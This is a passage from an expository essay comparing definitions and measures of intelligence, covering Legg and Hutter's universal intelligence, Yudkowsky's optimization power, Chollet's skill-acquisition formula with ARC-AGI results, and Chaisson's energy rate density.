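The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that changing the machine changes the number of errors a similar ideal predictor makes only by a constant, but that no such guarantee is possible for AIXI. A predictor sees what happens whatever it predicted, so evidence eventually corrects a bad start, but an agent sees only what follows from its own actions. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that leaving some routine would end all reward, it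 will keep to the routine as long as the reward stays reasonably high, and will never discover its mistake.

People could avoid such a perverse machine by choosing a "natural" one, but there is no accepted definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by considering how easily machines can imitate one another, but his equations had no solution. Requiring that a short program can translate between the chosen machine and some standard machine does not help either, since someone has to choose the standard. Legg and Veness chose a simple machine, and their results stayed much the same when they changed details such as the number of symbols, but these were small changes to a single machine.

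Legg and Veness also suggest a machine that resembles the real world, so that an environment's weight reflects how likely an agent is to meet it. This would make the scores more useful, but they would measure success in our kind of world. Thorndike's proposal to weight mental tests by how well they predict some outcome makes the same trade-off.

### No free lunch

Another objection comes from the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Every algorithm does equally well on average over all possible problems, if the problems are weighted equally. Suppose a program is given the digits 1, 1 and has to predict whether the next digit is 1 or 0. If all sequences are equally likely, the earlier digits don't help, because half of the sequences that start with 1, 1 continue with 1 and half with 0. A program that predicts the pattern will continue is therefore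 right exactly as often as one that predicts it will break.

Some critics concluded from the No Free Lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorem requires all environments to have equal weight, and that they do not weight them equally. But this means that one agent can be better than another on average only because some environments count for more, and the choice of reference machine determines which ones. Hibbard proved a No Free Lunch result for a version of the measure with finite machines and took it as a reason to look for a less abstract measure.

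In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) draw a different conclusion from the theorem. They argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none for each task if it had to learn infinitely many, and they classify Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". However, an agent doesn't have to divide its effort equally. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so a finite number of them account for nearly the whole score. A measure can also be useful even if no agent reaches the maximum score.

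Their argument is stronger as advice about what to build. A system that specializes in one task, as AlphaFold does in predicting protein shapes, can usually do it better than a system that must also do unrelated tasks such as folding laundry. They would judge an AI system by how quickly it learns new tasks.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

One of Goldfeder's co-authors is the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun. In an episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck published on 15 December 2025, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and called the concept "complete BS", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised, though people think of it as general. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because people don't have enough memory to search through the possible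 moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains and AI foundation models as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

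LeCun and his co-authors replied in their 2026 paper that they were not confusing the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, they wrote, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their memory, time and attention are finite.

The two men disagree more about what "general" should mean than about what people can do. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet, because unlimited time makes up for a lack of intelligence. Legg and Hutter observe that an agent might eventually solve a hard problem just by trying a vast number of solutions. LeCun's standard is so strict that no finite system could meet it, so neither a child nor a chess program would count as general. Generality can instead be a matter of degree. A child can learn far more kinds of things than a chess program can, but still can't learn most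 of what is computable.

### Optimization power in bits

Universal intelligence is an average over imagined environments. In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure that applies to a single result in the real world. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, he starts with a list of possible outcomes in the order of the agent's own preferences, and counts those at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

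optimization power = log₂(number of possible outcomes / number at least as good)

An agent has about 10 bits of optimization power if it achieves an outcome in the best thousandth of possible outcomes, and about 20 bits if the outcome is in the best millionth.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where efficiency is optimization power divided by the resources used. Suppose a thief wants to open a lock with 10,000 possible codes, only one of which works. Opening it takes log₂(10,000), or 13.3, bits of optimization power, whether he tries 5,000 codes in order or works out the right one in five attempts by listening to the mechanism. Optimization power alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two methods, but efficiency does. If the resource is attempts, the first method gets 0.0027 bits per attempt and the second gets 2.7.

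Dividing by the number of attempts makes scores for problems of different sizes incomparable, even when attempts are the only resource. With 100,000 possible codes, opening the lock is worth 16.6 bits, but trying codes in order takes about 50,000 attempts. The patient thief's score falls to 0.00033 bits per attempt, an eighth of what it was, although his method is the same. The score falls because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of codes, while the number of attempts grows in proportion to the number of codes.

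Raw optimization power can also give an agent credit for things it did not do. Someone who wants the sun to rise tomorrow will get a very good outcome compared with a random arrangement of matter. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures, includes a default distribution, which can represent what would probably happen if the agent did not act. Measured against that default, the person gets almost no credit for the sunrise. This requires knowing what would have happened without the agent, which is much harder for a general's victory than for a sunrise.

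### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later divided the work of intelligence into prediction, which is anticipating what will happen, and steering, which is choosing actions that lead to a preferred outcome. The book's website explains the division in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*.

Predictions have an objective score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky and a 20% chance of a grey one. If she earned points equal to the probability she gave to the actual result, she would average 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points by forecasting honestly and 0.8 by claiming to be certain of blue. If she earned the logarithm of that probability instead, an honest forecast would give her the highest average. She would average −0.72 with the honest forecast and −0.79 if she claimed 90%,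 and if she claimed certainty she would lose infinitely many points the first time the sky was grey. The logarithm also gives the same total whether she predicts the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that no other rule has both advantages.

Steering has no such score, because an observer has to know what an agent wants before judging how well it steers. Generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally good at steering, but they want opposite results, so the same outcome can't count as a success for both.

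Prediction and planning overlap in practice, because making good predictions often requires planning experiments. LeCun, who dismisses fears like Yudkowsky's about AI, describes intelligence in much the same way, as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

However, the objective score for prediction does not produce a general measure of intelligence. It ranks forecasters who answer the same questions, but it does not determine which questions to ask. The stock market predicts share prices better than almost any person but makes no predictions about the weather. To compare it with a weather forecaster overall, someone would have to decide how much weight to give share prices relative to rain.

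### Whether the definition confuses intelligence with power

A comment on Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*, apparently by the economist Robin Hanson, objected that wealth and power also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw optimization power.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revived the objection in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (May 2026). He recalls defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone then asked him whether Donald Trump was therefore the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel conceded that he had in effect defined power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mainly from the authority and trust that make many people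 cooperate, not from superior scheming.

Adding more domains does not answer this objection, because power helps with almost any goal, just as general intelligence is supposed to. A dictator can order engineers to build a bridge, doctors to treat him and composers to write a symphony.

The most promising fix is to compare people who have the same resources. Bridge tournaments do this by using the same deals at several tables and scoring each pair against others who held the same cards. Stalin's achievements would then count only to the extent that they exceeded what other people could have done in his position. The computer scientist John McCarthy had something similar in mind when he defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Universal intelligence already compares agents with equal resources, because every agent enters the same environments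 with the same possible actions. Patel's objection therefore applies much more to the informal definition and to raw optimization power than to Legg and Hutter's formula.

Giving people equal resources only at the start would not be enough, because Stalin, a cobbler's son who rose to rule the Soviet Union, would still score very highly. His rise took both skill and luck, and a single life does not show how much of each. Legg and Hutter make a similar point with a game in which a stranger hands over a $10 note each time the player answers "yes", but shoots the player at the thirteenth "yes". Someone too dim to see the pattern might answer "no" and survive, yet "yes" was the intelligent answer given what the player knew. Separating skill from luck requires averaging over many different situations, which again requires weights for the situations.

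Dividing by the resources used lowers a dictator's score, since he uses the labour of millions, but it can also rank simple devices above people. A thermostat that keeps a room within one degree, when the temperature could otherwise be anywhere in a 32-degree range, achieves 5 bits using hardly any energy. A person who kept the room equally steady by tending a fire would use far more. Yudkowsky can exclude the thermostat because it works in only one domain, but he would then need a rule for how many domains are enough.

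It is also unclear whether computing power is a resource, like money, or part of the mind. Legg and Hutter think a definition of intelligence should not mention efficiency. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an impossibly large table of stored answers as intelligent if it performed well enough. Leike and Hutter proved that a table which copies AIXI's first moves can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. On Yudkowsky's definition, the rat would score higher than the person, and the table would score very low.

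Patel also considers defining intelligence more narrowly, as skill with abstract concepts and rotating shapes. He observes that the most powerful people are not the most skilled at these, and guesses that this skill may be less closely related to extreme power than height is. This definition would separate intelligence from power, but it would leave out the mental ability to judge and persuade people.

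How intelligent an agent is by this definition also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Patel notes that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, while Britain became powerful partly because it had so many people like him. A reader replied that thousands of cooperating copies of an AI system could likewise achieve what no single copy could. A country or a group of programs can count as one agent that includes its members' brains or processors. Stalin's achievements would then belong mostly to the Soviet state, whose officials, soldiers and engineers did nearly all of the work.

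## Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The definitions in the previous section mostly judge an agent by its results. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill alone is no evidence of intelligence. Developers can give a program skill by building in the necessary knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by supplying so much training data that the program rarely encounters anything new.

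In his extreme example of gaining skill from large amounts of data, a program stores every situation it has seen together with a good response, and treats each new situation like the most similar stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, although it hardly generalizes at all. A real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably. It could also play with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

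Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, and whatever enabled them to learn chess probably helps them learn other things. The programmers did the learning for a chess program. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

### Chollet's formula

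Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. His formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [w × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The scope is the set of tasks in the average. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as success, and w is the value someone places on reaching it. C is a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of C, so a system that succeeds only some of the time gets a lower score.

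The other three terms depend on the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Suppose this program is 1,000 bits long.

- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If 900 bits are missing, P is 0.1.
- E stands for experience. At each step of training, it counts the bits of the solution that an ideal learner in the system's position could have gained, and divides them by 1,000. A slow learner misses information that then counts again later, so its E can be greater than 1.
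- GD stands for generalization difficulty. It is the share of the solution still missing from the initial system and the shortest program that would have been perfect in training, taken together.

One of Chollet's examples shows how a program that fits its training data perfectly can fail on new data. A system is trained on two numbers, −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both but gives the wrong answer for −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both numbers and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

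Now suppose two systems reach the same skill, one after 100 examples and the other after 10,000. Each example offers 9 bits that the learner lacks. The fast learner absorbs all of them and the slow learner about one in a hundred. A third system starts with 900 of the 1,000 bits because its developers programmed them in. If success is certain and w and θ are both 1, the scores are:

| System | Examples needed | P | E | GD | Score |
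|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.1 | 90 | 0.5 | 0.0055 |
| Programmed system | about 11 | 0.9 | 0.1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

The fast learner scores 90 times as high as the slow one. The programmed system needs the fewest examples but scores lower than the fast learner, because it lacked only 100 bits at the start and its generalization difficulty can't exceed 0.1.

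The score depends on which tasks it covers and how much each one counts. Universal intelligence averages over all computable environments, but Chollet thinks researchers should use tasks that matter to people. He regards human intelligence as specialised too. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

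### Wang's definition

The computer scientist Pei Wang has argued since the 1990s that intelligence is a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings despite having "insufficient knowledge and resources". Such a system has limited speed and memory, must handle new tasks at any moment and under time pressure, and cannot restrict what those tasks are about. A program that sorts lists is not intelligent by this definition, because it has a correct procedure and enough time to carry it out. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability", though he accepts that a system with a fixed ability often works better in stable surroundings.

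Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence is closer to the rate at which skill grows than to its present level. People start life with roughly similar abilities, so an adult's skill is some evidence of how fast they learned. A computer program's skill is weaker evidence of this because the program may have had all of it from the start.

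Chollet's formula counts information but not time or computing power, although he suggests researchers could add them. A system that spent a century on each answer could therefore score highly, but it would not meet Wang's requirement to work under time pressure. Chollet also gives credit only for training that ends in success. But for Wang, a system adapts if it adjusts sensibly to its past experience, even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse.

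They also disagree about measurement. Wang thinks researchers can sometimes tell which of two similar systems is more intelligent, but that a number could only give a system's rank among those compared. He considers it pointless to give human problems to a robot with entirely different senses.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published a test along with his definition. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them in a private set. Each puzzle has about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, the rule is to move a red shape until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has three attempts to get every square right.

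This design keeps experience low by giving everyone the same few examples. It limits priors by requiring only knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as knowing that objects persist, knowing that some things pursue goals, and being able to count small numbers. The private puzzles are new to developers as well as to their systems. But Chollet acknowledged that he had not measured the puzzles' generalization difficulty or shown that scores predicted success at anything else.

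ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but had harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Chollet had suggested a similar change in 2019, with a score based on how much feedback the test-taker needed. The number of actions a player takes roughly measures experience in his sense, because each action brings new information.

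Scores rose quickly on every version. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 went from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition was 24%, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in all passed 85%.

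In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. Later models have two scores. One comes from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other uses an adapter for a particular company's models that also preserves their reasoning between moves.

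| Model | Standard setup | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% for $26,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (reported December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (reported December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (reported December 2026) | 81.2% | – |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the later ones from Faisal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so if experience is measured in actions, it learned the games faster than a typical person. In the standard setup, the model cost less to run at maximum reasoning effort than at medium effort because it needed fewer actions. At medium effort, it scored 38.6% at a cost of $48,000.

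These scores measure only part of Chollet's formula. In 2019 Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text before they attempt a puzzle, so the leading models are outside the comparison he intended. Their results show that they can work out unfamiliar rules from little evidence, but not how much earlier learning this required.

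ARC-AGI also has no common scale across versions, since 91% on version 2 and 81% on version 3 are scores on different tasks. Faisal reports that the organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Models that have finished training

Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. Wang does not count learning that ends in a fixed ability as adaptation, and Chollet treats a frozen program as a product of intelligence, not an intelligent system. Taken literally, these views would make a released model unintelligent, however well it performed.

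A model with fixed weights can learn from the text it is working with and from its own notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games. Its agents try short series of actions and record confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. With these records, the model can do things it could not do at the start of the game.

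The case of Henry Molaison also suggests that intelligence does not require permanent learning. Brain surgery in 1953 left him almost unable to form lasting memories of new facts and events, but two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test. He could still reason about an unfamiliar problem while he kept it in mind. A model that can do the same has some intelligence in Chollet's sense, unlike a chess program that cannot learn even during a game.

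It is less clear whether notes and stored reasoning are part of the system. In July 2026, a low ARC-AGI-3 score puzzled the developers of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the test setup. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore measures a model together with its memory setup.

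### Pretraining and priors

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. The model is a very slow learner if pretraining counts as experience, but it may learn about as fast as a person or faster if pretraining corresponds to human evolution and so belongs with the priors.

The choice makes a large difference to the score, even though the model and its performance stay the same. Suppose a model has 600 of a solution's 1,000 bits after pretraining and gets the other 400 from a puzzle's examples. If its experience is counted from the end of pretraining, P is 0.6, E is 0.4, and the score is at most 0.4. If its experience is counted from the start of pretraining, and it absorbed only one in a hundred of the relevant bits presented there, E is 60.4 and the score is at most about 0.017.

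Supporters of the comparison with evolution can point out that people also begin with a brain that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. However, Chollet notes that evolution can encode only a little information in DNA, and only about stable features of the world. People could not have inherited knowledge of a programming language this way. Wang distinguishes evolution from learning by how changes arise. In evolution, changes occur independently of experience and then survive or disappear, whereas in learning they depend on the system's experience. Pretraining adjusts the weights in response to the text, so by this test it counts as experience.

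An adult who takes an ARC test also has decades of experience, which the number of actions in a game doesn't include either. GPT-6 Astra and the human testers it is compared with are therefore both experienced learners, though GPT-6 Astra has read far more.

Priors are even harder to measure than experience. No program can find the shortest solution to every task, and Chollet calls it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. The size of a program is a poor substitute, because only knowledge relevant to the task counts. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) presents a system with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. It searches for rules using hand-built detectors for basic concepts. These detectors may contain few bits, but they were chosen for puzzles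 like these.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by starting with an untrained network. CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and colleagues, used no pretraining or outside data and scored 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde reports training a small model from scratch in an hour and a half and argues that ARC is still far from solved as a test of learning from little data. Faisal reports that another small model trained from scratch had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard by December 2026. These scores are better evidence of efficient learning than the higher scores of pretrained models. But nobody can remove a person's priors in the same way, and psychologists have not settled what people know at birth.

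### What a system can do

Another objection is that what a system can do matters more than how it learned to do it. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), replying to Wang in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argue that success at tasks should have a somewhat larger role in his definition, as it does when people call animals or human experts intelligent. A patient choosing a surgeon cares about the surgeon's results, not whether the surgeon needed 100 or 10,000 operations to become good. This is also a reason to speak of an AI system's capabilities instead of its intelligence.

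Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when people only want a system to do a particular task. He is concerned with tasks that nobody planned for, and OpenAI Five's victories over champions were a poor guide to how it would handle those. This is a good reason to measure learning as well as skill, but not to define intelligence by learning alone. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes this position, accepting that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubting that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it.

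Efficiency cannot replace skill, because a system may learn quickly and then stop improving. Suppose one system answers 60% of questions correctly after 10 examples but never does better, while another needs 50 examples to reach 60% and 1,000 to reach 95%. The quick learner is more efficient if the threshold for success is 60%, but gets no credit if it is 95%. Chollet recommends comparing systems at a level that both can reach, which here would ignore everything the slower learner achieves above 60%.

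## Energy flow per gram as a universal scale

Chollet's score depends on which tasks someone includes, but the American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed a measure that doesn't use tasks. He calls it energy rate density, the amount of energy that flows through a system per unit of time and mass. Anyone who knows a system's mass and how fast it uses energy can calculate its energy rate density, whether the system is a galaxy, a mouse or a laptop.

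Chaisson usually gives it in ergs per second per gram. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so 1 watt per kilogram is 10,000 erg/s/g. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^33 ergs a second and has a mass of about 2 × 10^33 grams:

4 × 10^33 / (2 × 10^33) = 2 erg/s/g

A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 2 × 10^8 ergs a second, and weighs about 1,400 grams:

2 × 10^8 / 1,400 ≈ 143,000 erg/s/g

Chaisson assumes a slightly lighter brain and rounds the result to 150,000. Per gram, more than 70,000 times as much energy flows through the brain as through the Sun.

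The brain comes out ahead only because of the division by mass, since the Sun's total output is about 2 × 10^25 times the brain's. Chaisson (2011), in *Energy Rate Density as a Complexity Metric and Evolutionary Driver*, reasons that life on Earth is probably more complex than any star or galaxy, so a measure of complexity has to allow for size. His main values follow the order he expected:

| System | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
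|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 |
| Sun | 2 |
| Plants | 900 |
| Human body | 20,000 |
| Animals, on average | 40,000 |
| Human brain | 150,000 |
| Human society | 500,000 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 2.7 × 10^7 |

*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014), a later review, lowers the Milky Way's value to about 0.1 by including dark matter, which adds mass but hardly any light.

### Complexity or intelligence

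Chaisson proposes energy rate density as a measure of complexity (he means the intricacy and variety of a system's connected parts). He prefers it to measures based on information, which he finds hard to define and harder to apply. Counting genes, for instance, would rank a person (about 22,300) as simpler than a banana (37,000) or an apple (57,000).

Chaisson has twice warned against treating the scale as a measure of intelligence. A caption in Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, describes it as a proposed measure of complexity, "not necessarily of intelligence", and in the 2014 review he denies any link to "raw intelligence". But he also suggests in the review that comparing the energy rate densities of brains "could be a better sign of intelligence, if only data were available". The comparison is with the ratio of brain mass to body mass, which some neuroscientists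 treat as a sign of intelligence and by which crows and ravens match some primates.

He reasons that people devote 20 to 25% of their body's energy to the brain, compared with 7 to 12% in great apes and much less in birds. However, that percentage is the brain's share of the body's energy use, while energy rate density is the brain's energy use per gram of brain. An animal could be high on one measure and low on the other.

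The table also looks like a ranking of intelligence, with stars near the bottom and brains and societies near the top. Later users have mostly kept to Chaisson's stated purpose. *What can we learn from a master plot of energy rate* (van Duin, 2024) reports that other researchers have applied the measure to computer processors and to pairs of stars, in both cases to gauge complexity.

### Brains, hearts and birds

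If energy rate density measured intelligence, it should clearly separate people from mice. Chaisson gives mouse brains about 100,000 erg/s/g, two-thirds of the human value, and lizard brains about 50,000. Total energy use differs far more, since a mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams and so uses about 0.004 watts, a five-thousandth of what a human brain uses. Dividing by mass removes nearly all of this difference. It also discards overall brain size, which best predicted how primates ranked in the experiments that Deaner's group combined.

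Brain mass varies about a millionfold between insects and whales, but Chaisson finds that nearly all brains have values within a few multiples of 100,000. The remaining differences do not match differences in intelligence. A baby's brain has a value several times an adult's. Chaisson gives a typical value of 200,000 for primate brains, which is higher than his figure for people, although he says that people have the highest value of any living primate.

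Other organs score as high as the brain or higher. Chaisson estimates that the heart uses 15 watts. An adult heart weighs about 300 grams, so its value is about 500,000, more than three times the brain's. He accepts that hearts and digestive tracts are about as complex as brains, and points out that nobody can live without them, which may be a reason to call the heart complex but not to call it intelligent.

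Whole bodies raise the same problem. Birds in flight have a value of about 90,000, compared with 20,000 for the human body. Chaisson thinks that flying makes birds more complex in some ways, but adds that it "does not make fliers smarter than us". The human value itself depends on what a person is doing:

| Activity | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 30,000 |
| Playing the violin | 50,000 |
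| Cutting down a tree | 80,000 |
| Cycling | 200,000 |

Chaisson takes these figures as evidence that more complex activities need more energy. Theodore Modis, in a comment printed with Chaisson's 2012 chapter, objects that nobody will accept that cycling is so much more complex than playing the violin. The physician Ken Solis points out that cycling uses more energy because it works the large muscles of the legs. In *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric* (2023), he argues that sewing or playing an instrument is a better candidate for a complex activity because it requires practised control of small muscles.

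### Jets, computers and chips

Chaisson's value for the Boeing 747-400 is 180 times his value for the human brain. The aircraft figure seems too high, since the 110 megawatts and 180 tons he gives work out at only about 6 × 10^6 erg/s/g, but that is still 40 times the brain's value. A household kettle that uses 2,000 watts and weighs 2 kilograms with its water has a value of 10^7 erg/s/g, which is higher than the recalculated figure for the aircraft.

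For computers, Chaisson calculated values mostly for machines he had used himself:

| Computer | Power | Mass | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1940s | 50 kW | 8.5 tons | 64,000 |
| UNIVAC, 1950s | 125 kW | 14.5 tons | 95,000 |
| Cray-1, 1970s | about 22 kW per cabinet | under 1 ton per cabinet | 320,000 |
| Desktop, 1990 | 250 W | 13 kg | 200,000 |
| MacBook, about 2012 | 60 W | 2.2 kg | 280,000 |

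The MacBook could do more than a million times as many calculations a second as ENIAC, but its energy flow per gram is only about four times as high. It is also lower than the Cray-1's, although Chaisson says the laptop was nearly as fast as early supercomputers.

Energy rate density measures the energy that passes through a system but not what that energy achieves, unlike measures that divide useful results by the energy used. Chaisson explains the high values of computers by how fast they process data, but their values also depend on how efficiently they do it. If engineers redesigned the MacBook to do the same work on 30 watts, its value would fall to about 140,000, from well above the human brain's to slightly below it. A less efficient design that used 120 watts would double the MacBook's current value.

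Energy flow per gram cannot distinguish between programs. A program has no mass of its own, so the value is for the computer running it. A laptop has the same value whether it runs a chess program that beats every human player or one that moves at random, provided both use the same power.

The value of a chip depends heavily on what counts as part of it. Solis reports that Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* (2001) gives 10^11 erg/s/g for the Pentium II, a processor from the late 1990s. A chip that used 30 watts would have to weigh only 3 milligrams to reach that value, so the calculation must leave out nearly all of the processor's mass. A modern AI accelerator, a chip for training and running AI models, shows how much this choice matters. These rounded figures assume that it uses 1,000 watts, or 1,700 watts with its share of the other equipment in the rack:

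| What counts as the system | Power | Mass | Energy rate density (erg/s/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare silicon | 1,000 W | 3 g | 3.3 × 10^9 |
| The module with its cooling parts | 1,000 W | 2 kg | 5 × 10^6 |
| Its share of a full rack | 1,700 W | 20 kg | 8.5 × 10^5 |

The highest value is almost 4,000 times the lowest, although the accelerator does the same calculations in every case. All three values exceed the human brain's, but including the accelerator's share of the building's mass could bring the value below the brain's.

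Chaisson's figure for human society depends on a similar choice. He divides the world's energy use, about 2,600 watts per person, by the mass of people's bodies alone. He argues that the people are the society and that buildings and roads are only its surroundings. Van Duin counts the buildings and roads because a society could not use so much energy without them. If each person's share of them weighed 100 tonnes, society's value would be about 260, less than a third of the value for plants. Van Duin notes that the mass of what people have built has grown faster than their energy use, so by this method society's value has been falling.

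### Machines and the singularity

Chaisson's 2012 chapter appeared in a book about the technological singularity, the point at which some writers expect machines to surpass human intelligence and perhaps replace people. In his graph, values rise for both societies and machines, but faster for machines. He concludes that a singularity, in the sense of a major step in evolution, "is indeed near".

He does not think the next singularity will be unique. He counts the origin of life and the birth of language as earlier ones, and sees no reason to consider the next one more important. He says his data are not accurate enough to tell whether machines will dominate people, merge with them or live alongside them, though he thinks coexistence is possible. He thinks people neither should nor could halt the growth of machines. Modis, by contrast, sees the rise levelling off for machines in the same graph,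 and expects growth in complexity to slow soon.

The graph is poor evidence about when machines will become more intelligent than people. By Chaisson's own figures, Daimler's 1899 petrol engine had a value of 220,000, so machines had passed the human brain on this scale long before the first electronic computer.

### Whether it measures complexity

Solis doubts that energy rate density is a good measure of complexity, which is a separate question from whether it measures intelligence. His most serious objection is that Chaisson's argument is circular, because Chaisson uses energy rate density to decide which systems are complex without comparing it with other measures. Similarly, a new test for heart attacks would seem perfect if a doctor counted only the cases it detected as heart attacks, instead of comparing its results with those of established tests.

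Chaisson's writings support this objection. *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems* (Chaisson, 2015) includes the rate of energy flow through a given mass in its working definition of complexity. Chaisson also once wrote that the Milky Way was as complex as a tropical forest, but in his 2014 review he dismisses this as a subjective impression and ranks galaxies below almost every living thing. Solis finds that ranking odd, because a galaxy contains stars and planets and should be at least as complex as its parts.

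Solis also objects that Chaisson describes his measure in terms of free energy, the energy that can do useful work, but often calculates it from total energy, including what the system wastes. An efficient system can therefore look simpler than a wasteful one. Van Duin makes the same point about machines. As engineers make them more efficient, their energy rate density falls, even though they may become more complex.

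Solis's best counterexamples are bacteria, with values taken from Chaisson's own book. The soil bacterium *Azotobacter* can reach 10^7 erg/s/g, which by this measure makes it more complex than a person riding a bicycle. *E. coli* can reach 10^6. The value is only 10^4 for a paramecium, a larger and more elaborate single-celled organism, and 900 for the average plant.

Van Duin collected the energy use and mass of systems ranging from a single protein to the observable universe, and plotted one against the other. Larger systems generally use more energy, but when small systems combine into a larger one, the energy use per kilogram typically falls, so parts can have much higher values than the whole. Van Duin's figures imply a value of 6 × 10^7 erg/s/g for cytochrome oxidase, a protein that cells use to get energy from food. This is about 400 times the value for a human brain. He concludes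 that the highest and lowest values seem to reflect how active and how small a system is, neither of which necessarily reflects its complexity.

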